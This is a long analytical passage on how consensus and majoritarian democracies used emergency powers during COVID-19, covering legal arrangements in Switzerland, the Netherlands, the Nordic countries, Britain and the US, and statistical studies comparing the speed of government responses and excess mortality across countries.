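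Until 22 June, the Bundesrat based all its health measures on the wider powers of the extraordinary situation, although it acknowledges that the powers of the special situation would have covered nearly all of them. The Epidemics Act also sets no six-month deadline, so the time limit on these wider powers was weaker.

Parliament then took over the economic and social measures that had no basis in existing law. The council decided on 8 April to seek a statute, sent the bill in August, and parliament passed the COVID-19 Act on 25 September 2020. It used a procedure in Article 165 of the constitution that lets a majority of all members in each chamber put an act into force immediately. An ordinary act has to wait 100 days while opponents may collect signatures for a referendum. An urgent act takes effect first, but if enough people sign, it lapses a year after its adoption unless voters have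 approved it. Some legal scholars called the COVID-19 Act a blank cheque because it largely delegated powers back to the council, though parliament knew how the council had been using them.

Opponents forced three popular votes:

| Date | What voters decided on | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2021 | The COVID-19 Act of September 2020 | 60.2% |
| 28 November 2021 | The March 2021 revision, including the COVID certificate | 62.0% |
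| 18 June 2023 | The extension that parliament passed in December 2022 | 61.9% |

Turnout in the second vote was 65.7%, exceptionally high for Switzerland, and protests declined afterwards. The votes measured public consent unusually directly, but they do not show whether voters approved of the emergency measures of spring 2020. The first vote came a year after the extraordinary situation had ended, and the act also funded business aid that many voters wanted to keep.

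### The Netherlands and the Nordic countries

Other countries that share power reached similar arrangements by different routes. The table sets their main pandemic powers beside the British and American ones.

| Power | Who could act alone | For how long | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, Article 185 | Federal Council | Six months, unless it has sent parliament a bill | Parliament, by rejecting the bill |
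| Switzerland, Epidemics Act | Federal Council | No fixed limit | Federal Council, or parliament by new law |
| Netherlands, temporary COVID-19 act (2020) | Ministers | Three months at a time | Lower house, regulation by regulation; either chamber, by refusing an extension |
| Norway, Corona Act (2020) | Government | One month, extended by another | One third of parliament |
| Denmark, Epidemic Act (2021) | Health minister | While the disease counts as a critical threat to society | A majority of a parliamentary committee, before rules take effect |
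| Finland, Emergency Powers Act (2011) | Government, once it and the president agree that an emergency exists | Up to six months at a time | Parliament |
| Sweden, COVID-19 act (2021) | Government | Until the act's end date | Parliament |
| UK, Public Health Act (1984) | Health secretary, for England | 28 days, not counting long recesses | Either House, by withholding approval |
| US, National Emergencies Act (1976) | President | One year, renewable without limit | President, or Congress, usually with two thirds of both chambers |
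| US state laws | Governor | Often 30 to 60 days, renewable | Varies; in many states the legislature |

The Dutch government began with local powers. The health minister instructed the chairs of 25 security regions, most of them mayors of large cities, who then issued nearly identical emergency ordinances. This was fast, but the ordinances restricted constitutional rights for months on a weak legal basis and without a vote in the national parliament. The temporary act replaced them on 1 December 2020. In May 2022 the Senate, where the governing coalition had no majority, refused a fifth extension, and the act lapsed within days.

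In the Netherlands, a district court in The Hague ruled in February 2021 that the government could not impose a curfew under a law meant for situations too urgent for parliament, since there had been time to debate the curfew there. An appeal court kept the curfew in force and later overturned the ruling. Meanwhile, both chambers of parliament passed a new legal basis within a week, so a legislature with many parties and two chambers could evidently act very quickly when a deadline forced it to.

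On 18 March 2020, Norway's government asked for the power to override statutes by regulation for six months. Parliament cut this to one month and required ministers to withdraw any regulation to which a third of its members objected. A third meant 57 of 169 seats, and Labour, the largest party, held 49, so no party could use the veto alone. This safeguard directly addresses the fear of lock-in, because a minority that reluctantly accepts a measure can later remove it without the majority's consent. Bargaining over it caused little delay, as the act took force nine days after the government proposed it. The act expired in late May. The first lockdown did not depend on the act, since the Infection Control Act of 1994 already allowed the authorities to close schools and ban events.

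Denmark lacked sufficient central powers for a lockdown when its prime minister announced one on 11 March 2020. The next day, parliament unanimously passed an amendment that moved authority from regional commissions to the health minister until 1 March 2021. The permanent law that followed the first emergency brought back some delay by giving a parliamentary committee the right to stop new restrictions before they take effect. Because Danish cabinets usually lack a majority, parties outside the government can decide whether those restrictions go ahead.

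Finland has no constitutional court, so parliament's Constitutional Law Committee examines the decrees that activate emergency powers, and parliament votes on them. The government used the powers from March to June 2020 and again briefly in 2021. In spring 2021 it drafted a separate bill to confine people to their homes, and withdrew it when the committee found it too vague.

Sweden's constitution provided for extraordinary law-making only in war or under the threat of war. Under ordinary law, the government could limit public gatherings but could not order a general closure of shops or restaurants. In April 2020 parliament gave it a temporary power to do so, on condition that each use went straight to parliament for review. The government never used the power, which lapsed at the end of June. A fuller law came only in January 2021, and ministers had originally planned it for that summer.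 The lack of a peacetime emergency clause may have lengthened the delay, but for over two months in spring 2020 the government could have closed shops if it had wanted to.

### Britain and the United States

Although the British government had a majority of 80 seats in March 2020, it bypassed ordinary law-making and imposed the English lockdown through regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. The regulations took effect on 26 March, and the Commons first voted on them on 4 May, the day the Swiss parliament reconvened. The Coronavirus Act passed both Houses in less than a week and covered matters such as court hearings, sick pay and the registration of doctors. It had a two-year limit and required a Commons vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers.

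British ministers chose not to use the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, under which emergency regulations lapse within seven days unless parliament approves them. The Commons renewed the Coronavirus Act by wide margins until its main powers expired in March 2022. The Court of Appeal rejected a challenge to the lockdown rules in December 2020. These reviews were real, but the parliamentary majority that gave the government its power also judged how it used that power.

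Executives played much the same part elsewhere in Europe. Governments alone decided 89% of the 1,688 legal acts that national authorities in 24 countries issued in response to the pandemic up to July 2021. Parliament decided 14% of each country's acts in Britain and Switzerland, the textbook cases of majoritarian and consensus democracy, and 31% in Norway. These figures count acts regardless of importance, but the similarity between Britain and Switzerland makes it hard to argue that only power-sharing countries needed to bypass their normal procedures.

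In the United States, emergency powers over public health belong mainly to the states. All fifty governors had declared emergencies by mid-March 2020, and their orders closed schools and businesses. The president's declaration of 13 March released money and relaxed federal rules, but lawyers still dispute whether he could have ordered the whole country to stay at home. State courts and legislatures later acted to limit governors' powers. The supreme courts of Wisconsin and Michigan struck down pandemic orders in 2020, and in 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited a governor's declaration to 21 days unless the legislature extends it.

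Federal declarations are much harder to stop. Congress can end one by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so ending one usually takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Presidents also renew declarations themselves, and the emergency Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than four decades later.

### Authority moves to the centre and back

Emergency law also changes the balance between national and regional governments. Kleider and Toubeau (2024), in *Evaluating Territorial Authority over Policy Responses to the Crisis*, tracked this balance in 13 democracies for each month of 2020. They scored regional authority over closures, gatherings and similar measures from 0, where regions could not alter national rules, to 3, where regions controlled all these measures and the national government only gave guidance. They also scored how national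 and regional leaders worked together, with 0 for informational meetings at most, 1 for consultation and 2 for binding joint decisions.

Eight of the 13 countries moved authority to the central government in the first wave. Three of them, France, Japan and Norway, had given their regions little power to begin with. The other five, Austria, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Switzerland, returned powers to their regions in the summer as cases fell. In the autumn, Austria, Belgium and Italy took back some of those powers, though fewer than in the spring. These shifts followed the urgency of the epidemic, as one would expect if governments centralised to act quickly.

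Regional authority did not change in Australia, Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States. Four of these five are majoritarian on the executives-parties dimension, while all five countries that centralised authority and then returned it had coalition cabinets. So coalitions could concentrate authority. The division of power between levels of government kept other countries from doing so. In April 2020, for example, the Canadian prime minister raised the possibility of using the national Emergencies Act, and the provincial premiers rejected it.

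Germany and Australia kept their regions' powers but had national and regional leaders make binding decisions together. Kleider and Toubeau regard this as an effective alternative to centralisation, though possibly a slower one, because joint decision-making bodies usually need consensus. Their own scores measure who held formal authority, not how quickly anyone used it or how many lives it saved, so the claim about effectiveness rests on case studies by others.

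### Does speed gained this way count for consensus democracy?

A critic could say that these countries moved fast only by ceasing to be consensus democracies. Legal scholars writing on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional debate, observed in 2020 that urgent decisions typically shift to the executive, as they did in Switzerland. If the Federal Council acted quickly because nobody could stop it, its speed would seem to come from concentrated power.

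The objection is correct that a fast Swiss lockdown does not show that bargaining among two chambers and 26 cantonal governments is fast. But emergency law means that a country need not concentrate power permanently to move quickly in a crisis, which is the practical question. The objection also leaves out the cabinets of Switzerland, the Netherlands, Norway and Finland, where several parties still shared the decision.

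This reply depends on the checks being restored and used, as they were for the broad restrictions of the pandemic. Norway's act expired after two months, Switzerland left the extraordinary situation after 14 weeks, and the Dutch Senate ended a law that the cabinet wanted to keep.

The record is less reassuring for measures that affect fewer people. The Federal Council banned al-Qaida by emergency ordinance in November 2001 and extended the ban three times, so it lasted ten years before parliament replaced it. In 2022 the council prohibited certain exports to Russia and Ukraine for four years under Article 184. According to an official consultation document published by Demokratis, the council extended that ban in November 2025 and only then ordered work on a statute. Neither ban was especially controversial, which may be why nobody forced an earlier vote.

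Governments have also overreached. In the Tinner family case, the Swiss Federal Council used its emergency powers to destroy files containing nuclear weapon plans, which interfered with the independence of the courts. Parliament's oversight delegation told it in 2009 to use such powers sparingly. In November 2020 the Danish government ordered farmers to cull all mink, without legal authority for much of the order. This shows that a cabinet in a hurry can act unlawfully even when parliament is sitting, although the order was not an abuse of an emergency clause.

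The clearest judicial finding came from Switzerland. On 19 March 2023, as UBS took over Credit Suisse, the Federal Council amended an emergency ordinance with a clause that let the financial regulator wipe out bonds worth about 16.5 billion francs. The Federal Administrative Court (2025) announced in *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* that it had revoked the regulator's order and found the clause unconstitutional, partly because the clause did not meet the constitution's conditions for emergency ordinances. About 3,000 people had appealed.

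The ruling took two and a half years, did not settle whether the bondholders would get their money back, and could be appealed. Swiss courts cannot strike down a federal ordinance directly. They examine one only when somebody challenges a decision based on it. Outside experts advising the council discussed a fast-track procedure for direct review, noting that judges already rule quickly on detention. Officials opposed it, arguing that judges would know no more than ministers about a crisis still unfolding. Review after the fact deters careless use of the powers and may compensate those harmed, but it comes far too late to correct a decision during the crisis.

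Across these cases, how long emergency powers last depends most on who must consent to extending them. Where parliament, or a minority within it, had to agree, emergency powers over the general public ended fairly soon. The American president can renew an emergency declaration alone, and many last for decades. Power-sharing helps because a single leader is less likely to control the parties that must approve an extension, as the Dutch Senate showed.

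### Reforms and disputes since 2024

Recent changes are mostly meant to strengthen review without slowing the first decision. Since December 2023 the Swiss government has had to consult parliamentary committees on draft emergency ordinances. The committees may have only a few hours to respond, and the government can ignore their advice. A further bill, based on a proposal by the senator Andrea Caroni, would require the government to report on why each emergency ordinance is lawful and how it affects fundamental rights.

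A committee of the upper house approved the bill unanimously in January 2026, according to the Swiss Parliament's preview of the summer session, *Vorschau Ständerat Sommersession 2026* (2026). The Federal Council accepted the duty for ordinances that rest directly on the constitution but opposed extending it to powers granted by statute, arguing that parliament had granted those powers deliberately. That exception would cover the Epidemics Act, the law under which the council governed most freely in 2020.

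Finland went further in granting new powers. In July 2024 parliament allowed the government to stop accepting asylum applications at parts of the border if another state was sending migrants to put pressure on Finland. Because the law departed from the constitution, it needed five sixths of the votes cast, and it passed by 167 to 31, only two votes more than necessary. It was to last one year, but parliament extended it to the end of 2026 despite the high threshold.

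In the United States, President Trump used emergency declarations in 2025 to impose tariffs on most trading partners without a vote in Congress. In February 2026, about a year after he imposed the first ones, the Supreme Court ruled that the law he relied on did not authorise tariffs.

The Dutch government also tried to use emergency law on asylum in 2024. It planned to suspend parts of the Aliens Act by decree and ask parliament for approval afterwards. New Social Contract, one of the four governing parties, objected that no emergency justified bypassing parliament, and in October the cabinet agreed to propose ordinary bills instead. A coalition partner had blocked the power before anyone used it, whereas the American tariffs stayed in force until the courts had finished reviewing them.

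## Cross-country statistics on how fast governments acted against COVID-19

Emergency law let most power-sharing governments skip their usual approvals in 2020, but a government can still hesitate to use such powers. Whether these governments hesitated can be tested statistically, because dozens of governments faced COVID-19 within a few weeks of each other and chose from the same short list of measures. The studies in this section measure how early or how strictly governments acted, not how many people died.

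### How researchers measure speed

The simplest measure of speed is the number of days between a country's first confirmed case and a particular decision, such as closing schools. Another is the number of confirmed cases on the day of the decision. A government that closed schools at 50 cases acted earlier in its epidemic than one that waited until 500, even if both closed them two weeks after the first case.

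Researchers often measure how fast governments acted with survival analysis, a method best known from medical research on how long patients live. They use it because it can include governments that had not acted when a study ended, and leaving those out would remove the slowest ones. For school closures, the method estimates the chance that a government whose schools are still open will close them on a given day, and how that chance varies with the country's characteristics. A government that never closed its schools is counted as having waited at least until the last day of the study.

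Both measures depend on testing. A country that tested little found its first case late and had recorded few cases when it acted, so it looks quick. Countries the virus reached late also look quick, because their ministers had already seen hospitals in northern Italy overwhelmed. Researchers can partly correct for this by controlling for the date of the first case or by comparing only countries whose first cases came on the same day.

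Most studies measure strictness with the stringency index from Oxford University's tracker of government responses. The index rates each country from 0 to 100 for each day, based on closures of schools, workplaces and public transport; limits on events, gatherings, and domestic and international travel; stay-at-home orders; and public information campaigns.

A high score can mean that a government acted late. According to the commentary *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*, governments in Japan and South Korea increased supplies of masks and began public education campaigns at least 14 days before their third death, and so avoided harsh restrictions. These measures add little to the score on an index made up mostly of closures. Such an index also scores advice lower than an order, even if people follow both equally well, which matters for a country like Sweden that relied heavily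 on recommendations. It records the rules a government announced but not how firmly the police enforced them.

### Comparing democracies with autocracies

Much of the early research asked whether democracies acted more slowly than autocracies, and its findings conflict. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of this literature, describes one study in which the most democratic countries had the mildest restrictions but the shortest response times. In another, by Chiplunkar and Das, autocracies had stricter rules before their first case, but democracies closed the gap within a week of their own first case.

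Larger samples give mixed results. Across 170 countries, having Chile's level of democracy rather than Turkey's was associated with closing schools 8 to 11 days sooner, after controlling for region, confirmed cases and government effectiveness. But across 186 countries and eleven kinds of measure, from school closures to debt relief, regime type made almost no consistent difference to how soon governments acted. That result held across 3,696 versions of a survival model, which varied the definition of democracy, the starting date and the controls.

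Neither finding tests the claim that sharing power slows governments down. Switzerland and Britain are both established democracies, so comparing Chile with Turkey cannot show which of their systems acts faster. The 186-country result concerns only the institutions that separate democracies from dictatorships, though researchers sometimes describe it as showing that political institutions did not matter.

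In the school-closure analysis, an index of how many political bodies constrain the executive had no detectable effect on when schools closed. Neither did having a president or strong regional governments. This is weak evidence that vetoes did not slow the first response, because the index covers autocracies as well as democracies and the test was a side check in a study of something else.

### Europe in March 2020

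Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit (2021) provide a more direct test in *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences*. They recorded when up to 31 European governments announced a national closure of schools and a national lockdown, and how many confirmed cases each country had by then. Because there were so few countries, they tested each factor in a separate model that also controlled for population.

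They had expected minority governments, governments with more coalition partners, and countries with two legislative chambers to act later, but none of these features had a significant effect. They suggest this was because decisions moved early to a small group at the centre of government, bypassing both parliament and long talks within the cabinet.

This is evidence against the claim in the phase where it should apply most strongly, but it is limited. With 31 countries, the models could detect only large effects, and most European governments announced their main restrictions within a few weeks of one another. Having a coalition government could have delayed a country's response by a day or two without showing up in the results. Single-party majority governments were also rare in Europe in 2020, so the models mostly compared smaller coalitions with larger ones.

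Other characteristics, most of them usually considered good, were associated with later action. An increase of one standard deviation in the World Bank's measure of government effectiveness was associated with almost three times as many cases on the day schools closed. The same increase in trust between people was associated with about 3.4 times as many. If cases doubled every three days, each difference would amount to a delay of about five days. Countries that scored higher on preparedness for health emergencies, or that brought experts into policy-making earlier, also acted later.

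Toshkov and colleagues suggest that less effective governments in poorer countries knew their hospitals could not cope, so they acted fast, while more capable governments may have been too confident. When the researchers controlled for income, hospital beds and the date of the first case, the effect of government effectiveness shrank from almost a tripling of cases to about a doubling. Fear of full hospitals therefore explains at most part of the pattern.

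This pattern makes the two kinds of democracy harder to compare. Consensus democracies tend to score higher on government effectiveness, and trust is high in the Nordic countries. If consensus democracies closed schools later on average, the reason might be their confidence rather than delay by coalition partners. Later closure also did not always mean inaction. In a worldwide comparison, governments with higher effectiveness scores closed schools later but introduced testing and contact tracing sooner.

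Who sat in cabinet seems to have mattered more than how many parties it included. Countries whose health or prime minister had a medical background closed schools with about a quarter as many cases as other countries, and those with a separate health ministry did so with about 40% as many. Both estimates come from a model that includes the two factors together with population and the date of the first case. They fit the idea that much of the delay came from governments being slow to recognise the danger.

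Adding a measure of enforcement doesn't change the findings much. Egger, Magni Berton and colleagues (2021), in *I do it my way*, scored the 23 largest EU countries on how far their rules limited freedoms and how intrusively governments enforced them. Differences between countries were more closely related to trust, national resources and experience of democracy than to checks and balances. These are associations between pairs of variables, so they can't separate the effect of trust from that of the wealth that often comes with it.

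### Why studies disagree about federations

Toshkov and colleagues also found that federal and decentralised countries acted later, which seems to support the claim. But *Federal Institutions and Strategic Policy Responses to COVID-19 Pandemic* (Shvetsova, VanDusky-Allen and colleagues, 2021) found that federations had stricter protective policies than other countries by the end of April 2020. The findings differ partly because the two teams counted different things.

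Toshkov and colleagues counted a closure only if it covered the whole country, so a federation whose regions closed schools one after another could appear late. Shvetsova and colleagues scored 15 kinds of measure in more than 1,660 regions of 73 countries. For each region, they used the strictest rule in force, national or regional, and averaged the regions, weighting them by population. On 24 April, the 19 federations averaged 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other countries averaged 0.56.

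Regional governments made up much of the difference. Their own rules averaged 0.28 in federations and 0.02 elsewhere. Regions tended to do more where the national government did less (a correlation of −0.51). This fits the redundancy argument, in which a region can make up for a national government that misses or ignores a warning. *Constitutional and Institutional Structural Determinants of Policy Responsiveness to Protect Citizens* (Shvetsova, Zhirnov and colleagues, 2020), an earlier working paper by the same team, illustrates this with Britain and the United States, whose leaders were both dismissive at first. British policy followed the prime minister's position, while American states and public agencies took strong measures despite the president's position.

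The comparison uses scores from one day in late April, so it shows how far governments went but not how soon they started. It also isn't limited to democracies, since its 19 federations include Russia and Venezuela. The index ignores informal advice, which makes Canada's national government look passive even though its public messages may have changed behaviour. The team's data on 64 countries from January to May 2020 show that democracies acted faster and more strongly. Shvetsova and colleagues report that federalism had a positive but less uniform effect.

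Their formal model assumed that every government that receives a warning acts on it, whereas the 2021 study examines when politicians leave the painful rules to another level of government. National governments did a smaller share of the work where an election for the national executive was closer (the correlation between their share and the time remaining was 0.54), but only the United States had such an election within the year.

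The researchers found no conclusive evidence that having more parties in the national government affected its share of the work. They were surprised that Switzerland's national government did most of the work, since the constitution and health care financing gave it a smaller role. They speculate that its multiparty government had less to fear from unpopular rules, but 19 countries are too few to establish this.

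Federalism and coalition government belong to different dimensions in Lijphart's scheme. The distinction matters for these results because evidence that regions delayed a national rule, or acted early themselves, doesn't show whether coalitions are slow or quick.

### Governments that copied their neighbours

Abiel Sebhatu and colleagues studied how OECD countries, most of them rich democracies, came to adopt school closures, lockdowns and similar measures. According to the Stockholm School of Economics' summary of their work, *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, other countries' policies strongly influenced these decisions. Strong democracies were slower to act but more likely to follow nearby countries. The researchers warn that copying may have led some countries to lock down too early or too late for their own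 outbreak.

Political scientists distinguish four ways policies spread: learning, competition, coercion and emulation (*The value conflict between freedom and security*). In March 2020 there was little evidence to learn from, so many governments were probably emulating others. Emulation can shorten the decision lag, because a neighbour's lockdown shows reluctant ministers that the step is possible and makes refusing it harder to defend, but it does not guarantee that the measure fits the problem.

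*The global viralization of policies*, a worldwide study of school closures, found that better-connected countries closed schools sooner. But *How does globalization affect COVID-19 responses?*, a study of more than 100 countries, found that more globalised countries had more cases at home before they first restricted international travel. Such countries lose more by closing their borders, which may explain why they waited.

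Copying between governments also makes the statistics less reliable. Toshkov and colleagues acknowledge that their models treat each country's decision as independent, because their sample was too small and the period too short to do otherwise. If one government's announcement prompted three others within days, the four closures provide much less information than four independent decisions would. The results for coalitions and for trust are therefore less certain than their margins of error imply.

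### Party politics after the first wave

Plümper and Neumayer's *The Politics of Covid-19 Containment Policies in Europe*, the study that bears most on the claim, follows governments beyond spring 2020. It tracks the stringency index day by day in 26 European democracies. It excludes countries with fewer than a million people, as well as Switzerland, the purest case of consensus democracy, which lacked data on one variable.

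They compared 25 March to 9 May 2020 with 27 October 2020 to 19 May 2021. In their model, each day's score depends on the previous day's score, the current death rate and characteristics such as income, age structure, intensive-care beds and politics. They measured how divided a government is by the probability that two of its members of parliament, picked at random, belong to different parties. This is 0 for a one-party government and 0.5 for a coalition of two equal parties. They measured how divided the opposition is the same way, and separately counted the veto players in the political system.

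Each day's score carries over into the next, so a small daily effect adds up. The table converts the coefficients into the eventual change in the index, in points out of 100.

| Difference between otherwise similar countries | First wave | Later waves |
|---|---|---|
| Government of two equal parties instead of one | −3 (not significant) | −10 |
| Opposition of four equal parties instead of two | −5 | +4 |
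| One more veto player | +2 (weakly significant) | −1 (not significant) |
| Prime minister's party further right by one standard deviation | +2 (not significant) | +3 |
| Trust between people higher by one standard deviation | −2 (not significant) | −4 |

In the first wave, only two political factors had a clear effect, the number of veto players and a divided opposition. Both effects were the opposite of what the theory predicts, and Plümper and Neumayer suspect they arose by chance. In the later waves, governments split among more parties had weaker restrictions. The difference was 10 points, a little less than one standard deviation of the scores at the time, which averaged 67. It would build up gradually, reaching about half its full size after 19 days.

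A divided opposition had the opposite effect, perhaps because it was less able to organise resistance. Proportional elections tend to produce more parties in both government and opposition, so the two effects partly cancel out. In the later waves, a two-party government facing four opposition parties would eventually score about 6 points lower than a one-party government facing two, rather than the 10 points lower expected from the extra governing party alone. First-past-the-post elections had no additional effect.

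### Uncertainty and the rally effect

Plümper and Neumayer give two reasons why politics hardly mattered at first, and the first is uncertainty. In March 2020 nobody knew which measures would work, so a party that wanted milder ones had almost no evidence to support its case. Italy had shown what might happen without measures, and most governments adopted strict ones on the principle that "much helps much". The scores of the 26 countries were closest together on 1 April, with a standard deviation of 7.2. In the later waves it never fell below 9.

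The second reason is the rally effect, a temporary rise in support for a government, and fall in opposition to it, at the start of a crisis. Governments became more popular whatever measures they chose. In Western Europe, people who had lived under a lockdown reported about 4% more support for the prime minister's party than people who had not yet done so. Opposition parties gained nothing by objecting. The German Greens, who were in opposition, backed the government's restrictions, Belgium's minority government made a deal with opposition parties, and an opposition politician temporarily became health minister in the Netherlands. Plümper and Neumayer argue that this support helped offset any weakness coalitions had in reaching decisions.

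Both conditions faded over the summer. Sweden had shown that a milder policy was possible, and both sides could cite some evidence from other countries. Restrictions had also shifted burdens onto the young, families with children and people who worked in shops and restaurants, so parties had voters to defend. Many governments were slow to lift rules when infections fell, and protests tended to start where rules were strict and cases few. By autumn, opposing some restrictions could win votes, and parliaments had begun to debate them again.

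The weaker restrictions under divided governments fit the veto-player model, since coalition partners wanted nearly the same thing in spring and their preferences diverged again in autumn.

### What the later waves imply for the claim

In these data the difference appeared months into the crisis, whereas the usual claim predicts the most harmful delay at the start. A consensus democracy may therefore be able to act as quickly as any other at first but find it harder to keep strict measures in place once voters and parties disagree about them.

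The evidence that divided government had no effect in the first wave is weaker than the contrast between the two waves suggests. The first-wave estimate, based on six weeks of data, is −3 points, but the margin of error runs from about −9 to +3, so the true effect could have been nearly as large as it was later. Plümper and Neumayer also ran a version that included only days when deaths exceeded one per million people. Its estimated daily effect was larger in the first wave than afterwards, but very imprecise.

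Their first period also starts on 25 March, after most European governments had imposed their main restrictions, so it shows how strict the rules were in the following weeks rather than how quickly ministers decided. Toshkov and colleagues provide better evidence on the speed of the first decision, and they also found no detectable delay in coalitions. The two studies support each other, but they cover almost the same countries.

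The later-wave result is statistically firmer but harder to interpret. Weaker restrictions could mean that coalition partners blocked measures the country needed, or that they rejected measures that were too burdensome. Plümper and Neumayer cite their earlier finding that reacting early mattered more than reacting strictly. They also admit that theories of institutions don't explain why governments tended to favour strict rules and oppositions milder ones. If the leading party had wanted fewer restrictions, a one-party government might have been laxer than a coalition.

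Veto-player theory also predicts smaller policy changes in either direction, not permanently milder policy. Under this theory, a divided government would have been slow to tighten the rules in October and equally slow to loosen them in spring. An average over the whole period cannot separate the two delays. The number of veto players, the variable closest to the theory, had no significant effect.

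How long party politics stays quiet may depend more on polarisation than on the number of parties. Plümper and Neumayer note that in the United States, which has only two large parties, partisanship strongly affected the states' choices from the start of the pandemic. They expect other sudden shocks to bring uncertainty and rally effects too, and politics to return each time, because every policy creates winners and losers. A shock that voters blame on the governing party might not produce a rally.

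Emergency law could also explain the change between spring and autumn, because parliaments regained influence just as the rally was fading. The statistics can't separate the two effects. They also don't compare the same country under two kinds of government, because only five national elections took place in the 26 countries during the study and none replaced the prime minister's party. The one partial exception was Bulgaria, where a non-partisan cabinet took office in the study's last days.

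## Cross-country statistics on COVID-19 deaths

Early or strict measures are justified only if they protect people, so several research teams have compared countries' death tolls rather than how early their governments acted. The most useful measure is excess mortality, the number of deaths above what was expected from earlier years. It includes people who died of COVID-19 without being tested and people who died of other illnesses because hospitals could not treat them.

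A government that tested little or hid deaths can look successful in official counts of COVID-19 deaths. *COVID-19 and democracy* summarises a study of 108 countries in which reported deaths were related more consistently to how open a country was with its data than to its type of regime. Some research on reported deaths concluded that autocracies responded better, but *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* links higher democratic quality to lower excess mortality and attributes the disagreement mainly to how deaths were counted.

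Excess mortality is still an estimate. The World Health Organization (WHO) used reported totals for some countries but had to predict the figures for others, as *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?* explains. Rich democracies mostly register deaths promptly, so prediction is a small problem for them, but their figures depend on which earlier years are used to calculate expected deaths.

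### Power-sharing inside the national government

Freiburghaus, Vatter and Stadelmann-Steffen (2023), in *Kinder, Gentler*, provide the most direct test of whether consensus democracies also do better in a crisis. They used the pandemic to fill a gap in Lijphart's performance record, which covers mostly normal times. They expected excess mortality to be lower in consensus democracies, in countries with larger cabinets, and in countries where the government bargains with organised interest groups (corporatism).

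The study tested these expectations with two regressions. The first, a cross-sectional regression, used one overall figure per country to estimate which national characteristics were associated with lower excess mortality. The second, a hierarchical time-series regression, followed each country through the pandemic and grouped the repeated observations by country, to account for conditions that changed over time. Power-sharing and a larger number of ministers were both associated with substantially lower excess mortality. The structure of the interest-group system was not associated with it.

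This power-sharing is horizontal and corresponds to Lijphart's executives-parties dimension. Vatter also measured this kind of power-sharing with Julian Bernauer in *Power concentration and power diffusion*, which uses four of that dimension's five features and leaves out interest groups. Their coding treats presidential systems as one-party cabinets, so the United States falls at the concentrated end of the cabinet scale even when Congress is blocking the president.

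Freiburghaus and colleagues attribute the result to high-quality decisions and coherent policy in consensus democracies. This applies Lijphart's argument about wise decisions to an emergency, and it needs a link between institutions and good decisions. Bernauer and Vatter suppose this link is deliberation. Politicians who must share power have to give reasons and listen to objections, which should improve their decisions. Bernauer and Vatter don't measure deliberation, because doing so for many countries would be very hard. They assume it increases as power is shared more widely.

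Some evidence supports the assumption. *Stronger democracies have seen fewer excess deaths during COVID*, an article in The Conversation, summarises a study of 78 countries. Countries had fewer excess deaths where governments were rated higher on consulting those affected, justifying their decisions and respecting counterarguments. The article cautions that the study did not follow countries over time and so cannot confirm a causal relationship. The rating also describes government before the pandemic, and much of that consultation may have stopped in the weeks when ministers ruled by emergency ordinance.

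The Nordic countries and the Netherlands are well known for coordinated bargaining with unions and employers. If this bargaining had no effect on deaths, as the finding on interest groups suggests, the advantage must come from how parties, cabinets and parliaments work together.

The finding on cabinet size is harder to explain in the same way, because Switzerland's cabinet is much smaller than Britain's. Cabinet size therefore measures something other than power-sharing, perhaps how widely a government can spread work and expertise among its members. Freiburghaus and colleagues suggest that majoritarian countries could make up for their disadvantage by adding ministers in a crisis. Their evidence doesn't establish this, since a country that has long had a large cabinet may differ in many ways from one that enlarges its cabinet in an emergency. New ministers also need staff and time to learn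 the job.

The time-series method is less useful for studying power-sharing than the number of observations suggests, because electoral systems did not change during the pandemic and cabinets seldom did. A hundred weekly figures for Denmark show in detail how deaths rose and fell there, but they are evidence about only one country with one set of institutions.

### Authority in the regions

Shafi and Mallinson (2025), in *Policy performance in crisis*, reach a less favourable conclusion about sharing power. They compared confirmed cases and deaths in 80 countries during 2020, using an index of regional authority that combines how much regions govern themselves and how much they share in national decisions. Their regressions also included the number of parties in parliament, population density, the share of people aged 65 or over, and how abruptly each government changed its policies from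 day to day.

Each additional point of regional authority was associated with about 15% more deaths (a coefficient of 0.138 on the logarithm of deaths, with a standard error of 0.021). In a model that replaced the index with a division into federal and unitary states, federations had about seven times as many deaths. Excluding autocracies gave similar results. The number of parties had no significant effect on cases or deaths.

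Shafi and Mallinson suggest that the difference arises because having several parties causes friction only while a government is making a decision, whereas federalism also causes friction afterwards, since regions carry out the policy and may do so differently or send conflicting messages. Parties could therefore lengthen only the decision lag, while regions could also lengthen the delivery lag. Shafi and Mallinson also expected federations and multiparty systems to keep policy unchanged for longer and then change it in larger jumps, but both groups changed policy about as abruptly as the others.

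The estimate for federations has a serious flaw, however. Shafi and Mallinson report 351 deaths per thousand people for the United States, 195 for Brazil and 149 for India, but 351 per thousand would mean that about a third of Americans had died. The figures match official death totals in thousands, such as the American count of about 350,000 at the end of 2020. Dividing by population gives roughly 1.1 deaths per thousand people in the United States, 0.9 in Brazil and 0.1 in India, whose official count probably missed many deaths.

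The regression did not control for population size, and it also appears to have used total deaths, since its predicted values are too large to be rates. A country of 330 million people with the same death rate as a country of 6 million will have 55 times as many deaths. Because large countries are more likely to be federal, federations would have had far more deaths in total even if federalism had no effect on anyone's risk. The sevenfold difference may therefore reflect size more than institutions, and only a new analysis of rates could show how much of it would remain.

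Even if the estimate were sound, it would not contradict the finding that power-sharing went with fewer deaths. The two studies tested different things.

| | Freiburghaus and colleagues | Shafi and Mallinson |
|---|---|---|
| Power-sharing measured | Among parties and institutions of national government | Between national and regional governments |
| Lijphart's dimension | Executives-parties | Federal-unitary |
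| Outcome | Excess mortality | Confirmed cases and deaths in 2020 |
| Countries | Democracies | 80 countries, including autocracies |
| Association with deaths | Lower with more power-sharing | Higher with more regional authority |

A country can share power widely in parliament without being federal, and vice versa. Denmark shares power widely in parliament and is unitary, so both results would predict a good outcome there, and a worse one in the United States. For Switzerland, which has broad coalitions and strong cantons, the two results would predict opposite outcomes. Both studies examined the number of parties. Shafi and Mallinson found no sign that having more parties increased deaths, although their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

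### Similar institutions, different outcomes

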